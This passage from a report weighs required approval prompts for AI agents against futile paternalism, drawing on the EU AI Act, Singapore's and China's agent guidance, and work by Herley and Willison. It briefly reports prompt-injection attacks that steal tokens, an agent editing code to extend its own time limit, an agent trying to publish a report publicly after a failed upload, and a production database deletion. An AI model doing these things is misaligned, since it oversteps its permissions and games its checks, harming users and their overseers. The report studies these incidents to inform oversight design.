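| How easily people avoid it | Easily, with a cheap gadget or a disconnected wire | With difficulty, because the bank controls the payment | Easily, by clicking "accept" |
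| Whether it spares low-risk cases | No | Yes, for small payments and firms with little fraud | In law yes, but many sites track people anyway |

Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Control over the friction probably mattered more than frequency, since drivers could disconnect the interlock themselves, while payers can't turn off a check that runs on the bank's computers. Frequency alone doesn't explain the results, because someone who shops online a lot may authenticate several times a week.

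Approval prompts run on the user's own computer, which makes them more like the interlock. A regulator could put the friction elsewhere, for example by requiring cloud providers, such as Railway in the PocketOS accident, to wait a day before erasing a database. This rule would also work with foreign and open-source agents, because they would still have to send the request to the provider. It wouldn't protect files on a laptop, and it would sometimes delay people who need to erase data immediately.

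The three rules also differ in how much they depend on people thinking. A seat belt protects a driver who resents it, and a fingerprint check keeps a thief out even if the account holder is paying little attention. Cookie banners, the weakest of the three rules, protect privacy only if visitors consider the question, and approval prompts depend on thought in the same way. The success of payment authentication is therefore encouraging for rules about delays, backups and identity checks, but it is weak evidence that a government can make people read prompts.

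### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law to require human oversight of AI systems. The requirement, in Article 14, applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

- Paragraph 1 requires providers (the companies that develop a system or put their name on it) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This includes giving them suitable interface tools.
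- Paragraph 2 states the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers also have to consider misuse they can reasonably foresee, which might include approving everything unread. A purely financial loss, such as a deleted company database, isn't obviously among these risks.
- Paragraph 3 says oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build it into the system or specify measures for the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it. This leaves room for selective friction.
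- Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. They must be able to understand the system's limits and watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system safely.
- Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have confirmed it separately, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

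The AI Act defines automation bias as the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They doubt that the provision will achieve much in this form, because providers only have to make it possible for people to stay aware of the bias. A sentence in the manual might be enough to comply, but people who know about automation bias can still click through repeated prompts without checking them.

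Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act is wrong to make the provider, or at least the provider alone, responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The provider controls the interface, but people also over-rely on machines because of their motivation and how their organisation works, and the deployer controls much of that. The deployer's duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. To prove that an overseer had been biased, a regulator would also need to know the right decision, which is often unclear.

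An amendment in summer 2026 also delayed most of the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Digital Omnibus package*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

Most coding and personal agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by existing safety laws, or if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and asylum. General programming, email and travel booking aren't on the list, though an agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered.

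The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the criteria for that category don't include whether a design is likely to cause automation bias. An agent could therefore ask for approval a hundred times a day and still fall outside the only article that mentions automation bias. The Act also doesn't treat people as deployers when they use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a person running an agent on their own files has no oversight duties.

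European payment law may affect ordinary agents sooner. When an agent shops for its user, the user may still have to complete the bank's authentication check, unless an exemption applies or the user has authorised the payments in advance. The law requires this human confirmation because the action is a payment, regardless of what software requests it.

### Rules and guidance written for agents

Singapore has published much more specific advice. Its technology minister announced a framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and includes feedback from more than 60 companies. It guides organisations that deploy agents but is not a law.

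IMDA, the agency that wrote it, recommends requiring human approval at important checkpoints, such as:

- high-stakes actions, including edits to sensitive data and final decisions in medicine or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, payments and messages
- unusual behaviour, for example when an agent opens a database outside its work
- limits that users set themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

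This is selective friction, and some of the details match the better-supported ideas from the experiments. Requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification before a person approves or refuses. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it. IMDA also advises organisations using OpenClaw to enforce approval through the software around the model where they can, rather than through prompt instructions.

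Two of IMDA's case studies show how differently companies apply the idea. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands or use the network. An edit approval lasts for one session, while a shell approval can be permanent for a project or command. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, and it can ask again about a suspicious command even if the user has approved similar ones. These additions are sensible, but a developer starting work on a new project could still face many routine prompts.

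Dayos, an enterprise software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't touch the riskiest 10%, which include production deployments and security changes. Other designs would rely on a person to catch a bad request of this kind.

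China is moving towards rules on user authorisation, but the main document so far is a policy plan. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued guidelines on agents (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*). The guidelines call for clear boundaries between decisions only users can make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent can make alone. Users must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them.

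The guidelines don't specify which actions belong in which group or what a confirmation should look like. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require registration, testing and recalls. For lower-risk uses such as office work and entertainment, the plan relies largely on companies to assess and regulate themselves. Many coding and personal agents would probably count as lower-risk. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees a wider shift in July 2026 from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules, so more specific requirements may follow.

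On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These concern how the companies govern themselves, and press accounts mention no requirement for an agent to stop and ask its user. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that broke its promises to gain an advantage would risk embarrassment but no fine.

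### Do any of these rules require evidence of attention?

None of these measures requires a vendor to show that users notice dangerous requests. Article 14 comes closest among the binding laws, because it requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". But it concerns what the design makes possible, so a regulator could accept a clear interface and a stop button. The technical standards that will support the Act could require more. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers would have to keep up with it.

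Singapore's guidance goes further by telling organisations to audit their human reviewers. It suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they answer, since few rejections or very short response times may mean that nobody is really checking. Extremely short response times are useful evidence, because nobody can understand a long command in half a second. The rejection rate, like Claude Code's overall approval rate, doesn't show whether people refused the dangerous requests.

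Planted test prompts avoid this difficulty. They also address Laux and Ruschemeier's worry about proof, because whoever plants a dangerous request knows that it should be refused. A regulator could require vendors to run such tests on a sample of consenting users and report how many dangerous requests the users caught. With 400 tests, each on a different randomly chosen user, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a catch rate of 14% from the 44% at which three stops a day become worthwhile in the invented example.

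The payment rules suggest how a regulator could use the results. It could limit how many dangerous actions get through and let vendors meet that limit with a person, an automatic reviewer, a sandbox or some combination. It could then reduce the required friction for vendors with good records. But besides test results, it would need reliable accident data, which is harder to collect for agents than for payments. Banks can usually establish that a payment was fraudulent because a customer disputes it, whereas a developer who loses a morning's work to an agent may never report it.

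## Is required friction sound engineering or futile paternalism?

A rule that makes agents stop for approval limits what people can do with software on their own computers. Limiting people's choices for their own good is paternalism, and critics of approval prompts add that the prompts don't even do much good. The charge of futile paternalism combines four claims:

- Friction doesn't work.
- Users don't want it.
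- The risks that users take are their own business.
- Better safeguards make it unnecessary.

Whether required friction works is a separate question from whether it is paternalistic. A compulsory typed confirmation that prevented the deletion of thousands of home folders would still be paternalistic towards people who had knowingly accepted the risk. A prompt meant to protect strangers isn't paternalistic, but it is futile if nobody reads it.

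### The case against friction

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that users are usually rational to ignore security advice. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If following it lowers the yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and a victim suffers harm H, the advice is worthwhile only if the burden of a year's effort is less than the expected harm it prevents, Δp × H.

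One of Herley's calculations concerns phishing, in which criminals steal passwords through fake websites. Users are told to check web addresses to spot these sites. Herley uses an estimate that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and supposes that each victim spends ten hours recovering. That averages 2.22 minutes per user per year. If checking addresses took a minute a day, each user would spend 365 minutes a year on it. The advice would take up 164 times as much of users' time as the attacks do, even if it stopped every attack.

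The same test gives a daily limit on how much of a user's attention an agent should take. In the invented example, preventing every accident is worth about four and a half minutes of a developer's time each working day, but a hundred prompts take more than twice that.

Herley also explains that friction builds up because people who write security advice treat users' attention as free. Each demands a little more of it, much as villagers overgraze a shared pasture. He estimates that an hour from every American internet user in 2009 was worth $2.6 billion.

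Herley's argument is weaker where a precaution works without users noticing. Browsers warn users when a website's security certificate is faulty, and Herley found "no evidence of a single user being saved from harm" by such a warning. But he notes that criminals avoided certificates because they didn't want to set off the warning, so it may have made some attacks harder. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers later simplified the warnings, showed them less often and made the safe choice automatic, which improved compliance and security. These changes fit Herley's own advice to ask for less and drop warnings that no longer help.

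Answering prompts takes time, and it also makes it harder for users to do other work while an agent runs. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says that Claude Code in bypass mode feels like "a completely different product". The default at the time needed constant attention, but in bypass mode he could leave the agent alone with a hard problem. He once asked it to get a new text-recognition model running on unusual hardware, and had breakfast while it worked. The task took 40 minutes and three more instructions from him. He finished three such projects in 48 hours, none of them a priority, while doing other work.

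In the same talk, Willison argued that nobody should use bypass mode, at least outside a sandbox. His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. A security researcher demonstrated this with a web page containing a request for help with "debugging", which tricked an agent into looking up access tokens and sending them to the attacker. Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can see private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world.

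Anthropic thinks approving every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety. Partly for that reason, it thinks regulators shouldn't yet require particular ways of supervising agents, and should ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and gains from lighter rules, but the experiments on approval prompts support its point about approving every action. They don't show that a rule covering only a few irreversible actions would fail.

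### The case for friction

Some industrial presses start only when the operator holds down two buttons at once. This takes a little effort every time, but it keeps both hands out of the press even if the operator is daydreaming. The designer assumed people's attention would lapse, so they didn't rely on a warning sign.

Platt (2011), in *When Security Doesn't Make Sense*, holds software designers to a similar standard. When users ignore security instructions, he blames designers for asking people to do "things that we knew, or should have known, that they wouldn't do". He wrote this in praise of Herley's paper. By the same principle, a vendor that knows people approve prompts by reflex can't treat those prompts as a serious safeguard. The principle does support friction that still works when users aren't paying attention, such as a day's delay before a deletion becomes permanent.

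In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that failure is a normal part of using agents. An agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. They cite The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

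Passi and Singh want products to include deliberate points of friction where people can inspect, redirect or halt an agent's work. They add that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. Without that information, they argue, users end up as moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over.

A developer's clean record is weak evidence that friction is unnecessary. If accidents happen at random and a developer has gone two years without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 a year (at 95% confidence). Showing at the same confidence that the yearly chance is below 5% would take almost sixty years without an accident. A vendor can learn much faster by pooling records from thousands of users, but those records describe last year's agents, with the access they had then. Across all users, the record isn't clean, since agents have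 already deleted production databases.

*--dangerously-skip-permissions*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that habits make this problem worse. If models improve slightly every two months, people who keep the same settings will gradually take larger risks without deciding to. The post accepts that someone who runs Claude Code on their own computer will probably be fine for now, but it recommends deciding explicitly which losses are acceptable, because an agent's benefits are easier to see than its risks.

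The post also argues that serious trouble starts well before an agent is capable enough to escape any restriction, with agents that run malicious code, steal information or acquire money. This is its answer to a fatalistic argument that the author finds common among people who worry about AI catastrophe. On that view, a user's permission settings don't matter, because today's agents are too weak to cause a catastrophe and a sufficiently capable one would escape any restriction.

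The argument about habits is plausible, though the post offers no data for it. The argument also counts against routine prompts. One reader replied that Claude Code asks for permission 100 times an hour and that they approve the requests without looking closely. That reader is getting into the habit of approving requests, and may well do the same with a more capable agent. The post recommends setting hard limits on how much damage an agent can do and then getting as much work as possible done within them, rather than adding more prompts.

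Automatic review may also leave people less able to catch what it misses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as an automated system takes over more work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in. The paper cites evidence from several fields that skills fade, but it doesn't test whether people who use an automatic reviewer become worse at spotting dangerous actions.

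People have little skill to lose in reviewing routine prompts, since Anthropic's testers caught hardly any of the commands that its reviewer missed. Losing skill could matter much more for an engineer who has to judge a change to a production system, which Anthropic still recommends people do themselves. But clicking "approve" all day is poor practice for making such judgments. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, which would preserve more of the relevant skill than prompts would.

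### Do users' preferences settle it?

Users' behaviour shows that many of them don't want constant prompts, but not that they reject all friction. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted an agent to check before changing critical code.

Herley treats people's behavior as good evidence of what is worth doing. If users across the population ignore a piece of advice, he concludes that following it takes more effort than the benefit justifies. This inference is reasonable when users bear the losses and have a fair idea of the risk. With agents, part of the loss often falls on others, and a user who has never had an accident can't know how likely one is.

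Mitchell and colleagues add that people can prefer products that weaken their judgment, citing research in which users preferred and trusted flattering AI models more than less flattering ones. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agents learn to produce plans that are easy to approve but not necessarily good. This loop is hypothetical, but it would mean that one person's careless approvals make the product worse for others.

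Before overruling users, though, a designer needs to know the risks better than they do. Herley doubted that security experts did, because they had almost no data on how often attacks succeeded. Agent vendors can use their logs to measure how often accidents happen. A vendor that published accident rates with and without a stop would have a much stronger case for keeping it than one that warned only of the worst possible outcome.

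### Whose risk is it?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may force people to do something only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. He allowed an exception for ignorance. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river.

Joel Feinberg developed this exception in *Harm to Self* (1986). Hard paternalism overrides a choice made knowingly and freely. Soft paternalism interferes only to stop a choice that isn't really voluntary, for example because the person doesn't understand what is about to happen, or to delay a choice long enough to find out whether it is voluntary. A confirmation prompt can fit this description closely, since it delays an action until the user says whether they meant it.

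Suppose an agent told to tidy up a folder is about to erase a hobbyist's own photographs. The hobbyist chose to use the agent but probably didn't choose this deletion, so stopping to ask is soft paternalism at most, and few people would object. But if the hobbyist has backups and has decided to risk losing a few files to avoid interruptions, a compulsory stop overrides a considered choice. The vendor should therefore turn the stop on by default and let an informed user turn it off.

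It is hard to tell whether a user is informed, because a person may accept the warning about bypass mode as automatically as any other prompt. A better warning might show which folders the agent could erase and whether each has a backup. The hobbyist's computer probably also holds other people's messages and passwords to shared accounts, so the risk is the hobbyist's alone only if the agent can't reach those.

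An employee who turns off an agent's stops while it works on an employer's production database is risking the employer's property. An employer that forbids this is protecting itself, as it does when it requires two signatures on a large cheque, so the charge of paternalism mostly fails. The employer can also choose to go without the stops. Under Mill's principle, a regulator has little reason to overrule that choice unless customers or others would also be harmed.

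Making an agent stop for approval may still be the wrong safeguard. Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025, and Wang and colleagues blame settings that let it change production systems during a development task. Without that access, nobody would have needed to notice a request to approve a dangerous action. But when the task is to change production, the engineer's own review is worth the interruption.

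Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic reviewer blocked the attempt. If such a report contained customers' medical details, the user couldn't accept the risk on the customers' behalf. Mill's harm principle would allow the law to require a safeguard, even if the user disliked it.

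But a prompt would make the customers' privacy depend on the attention of someone who might lose nothing by approving. A sandbox that prevents the agent from sending files outside it doesn't depend on that person's attention. A prompt is still useful when only the user knows whether a recipient should have the data, provided it shows what the agent is about to send.

Requiring users to answer a prompt is therefore easiest to justify when strangers are at risk, but that is also when the prompt is least dependable. Users are more likely to think carefully about a question about their own files, because they care about the files and know what they wanted, but there is less reason to make them answer it.

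### Do better safeguards make friction unnecessary?

Agents don't need to stop for the user before many actions, such as changing files that the user can restore in seconds or running an experiment on a disposable machine. Willison recommends running agents in a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer. He considers file access easy to restrict and network access much harder.

Willison is less satisfied with automatic review. In August 2026, he agreed that it is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that Anthropic's reviewer still missed 11% of the planted commands. He also described an attack he doubted it could stop, in which the instructions for a piece of software tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. Each step looks like ordinary setup, but the download tool steals data.

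Willison had predicted that coding agents would suffer a "challenger disaster" in 2026, a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986 after earlier flights had survived damage to the same seals. He hoped Anthropic's results would prove him wrong but wanted more independent confirmation. To address the remaining risk, he looked for ways to keep harmful data and tools out of an agent's reach rather than asking for the prompts to be restored.

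Wang and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary however good models become, because some of the information needed for a decision exists only in the user's head. For example, whether an agent can safely delete every temporary file in a project depends on how the user works with those files. If the user hasn't explained this, even a perfect model would have to guess.

The researchers also note that all 21 products they surveyed in spring 2026 relied on people to set or approve limits. They take this as evidence that companies had learned from experience not to trust a model alone. That argument looks weaker now that Anthropic has made automatic review its default, although users and administrators can still set limits.

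The argument about missing information is better, but it supports asking what the user wants more than asking for permission. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which letting agents ask clarifying questions raised their success on vaguely specified tasks by up to 74%. They suggest that agents look for ambiguities before starting work, while the user is still thinking about the task. An early question wouldn't interrupt an overnight job, and the user could answer it without working out what a command does. But some ambiguities appear only halfway through, and an agent that finds one just before an irreversible step has to stop, guess or skip that step.

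### What remains in dispute

Both sides mostly reject asking for approval of every action. Passi and Singh, who want deliberate friction, say agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review everything. Both sides also want firm limits on irreversible actions. Willison would enforce these limits with sandboxes, and Anthropic has its reviewer block some data transfers outright. Mitchell and colleagues want agents to seek explicit confirmation before consequential steps.

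Supporters and critics of required friction disagree about how much should depend on a person at the moment of danger. Supporters expect people to respond better to a rare, clear question than to the hundredth routine prompt, while critics expect people to approve the rare question just as readily. Nobody has tested this over months of real work, so confidence on either side goes beyond the evidence.

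A related disagreement is about the burden of proof. Herley wants an estimate of how often harm occurs before anyone asks users for effort, since otherwise almost any precaution can look worthwhile. People who design for rare disasters can't always wait for that estimate, because it would have to come from the accidents they are trying to prevent.

Average losses can also be misleading. A 5% yearly chance of losing $20,000 and a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of losing $2 million both cost $1,000 a year on average, so Herley's test allows the same four and a half minutes a day for each. A large company could absorb either loss, but a small business might survive only the first, so it could reasonably accept more friction to prevent the second than the average justifies.
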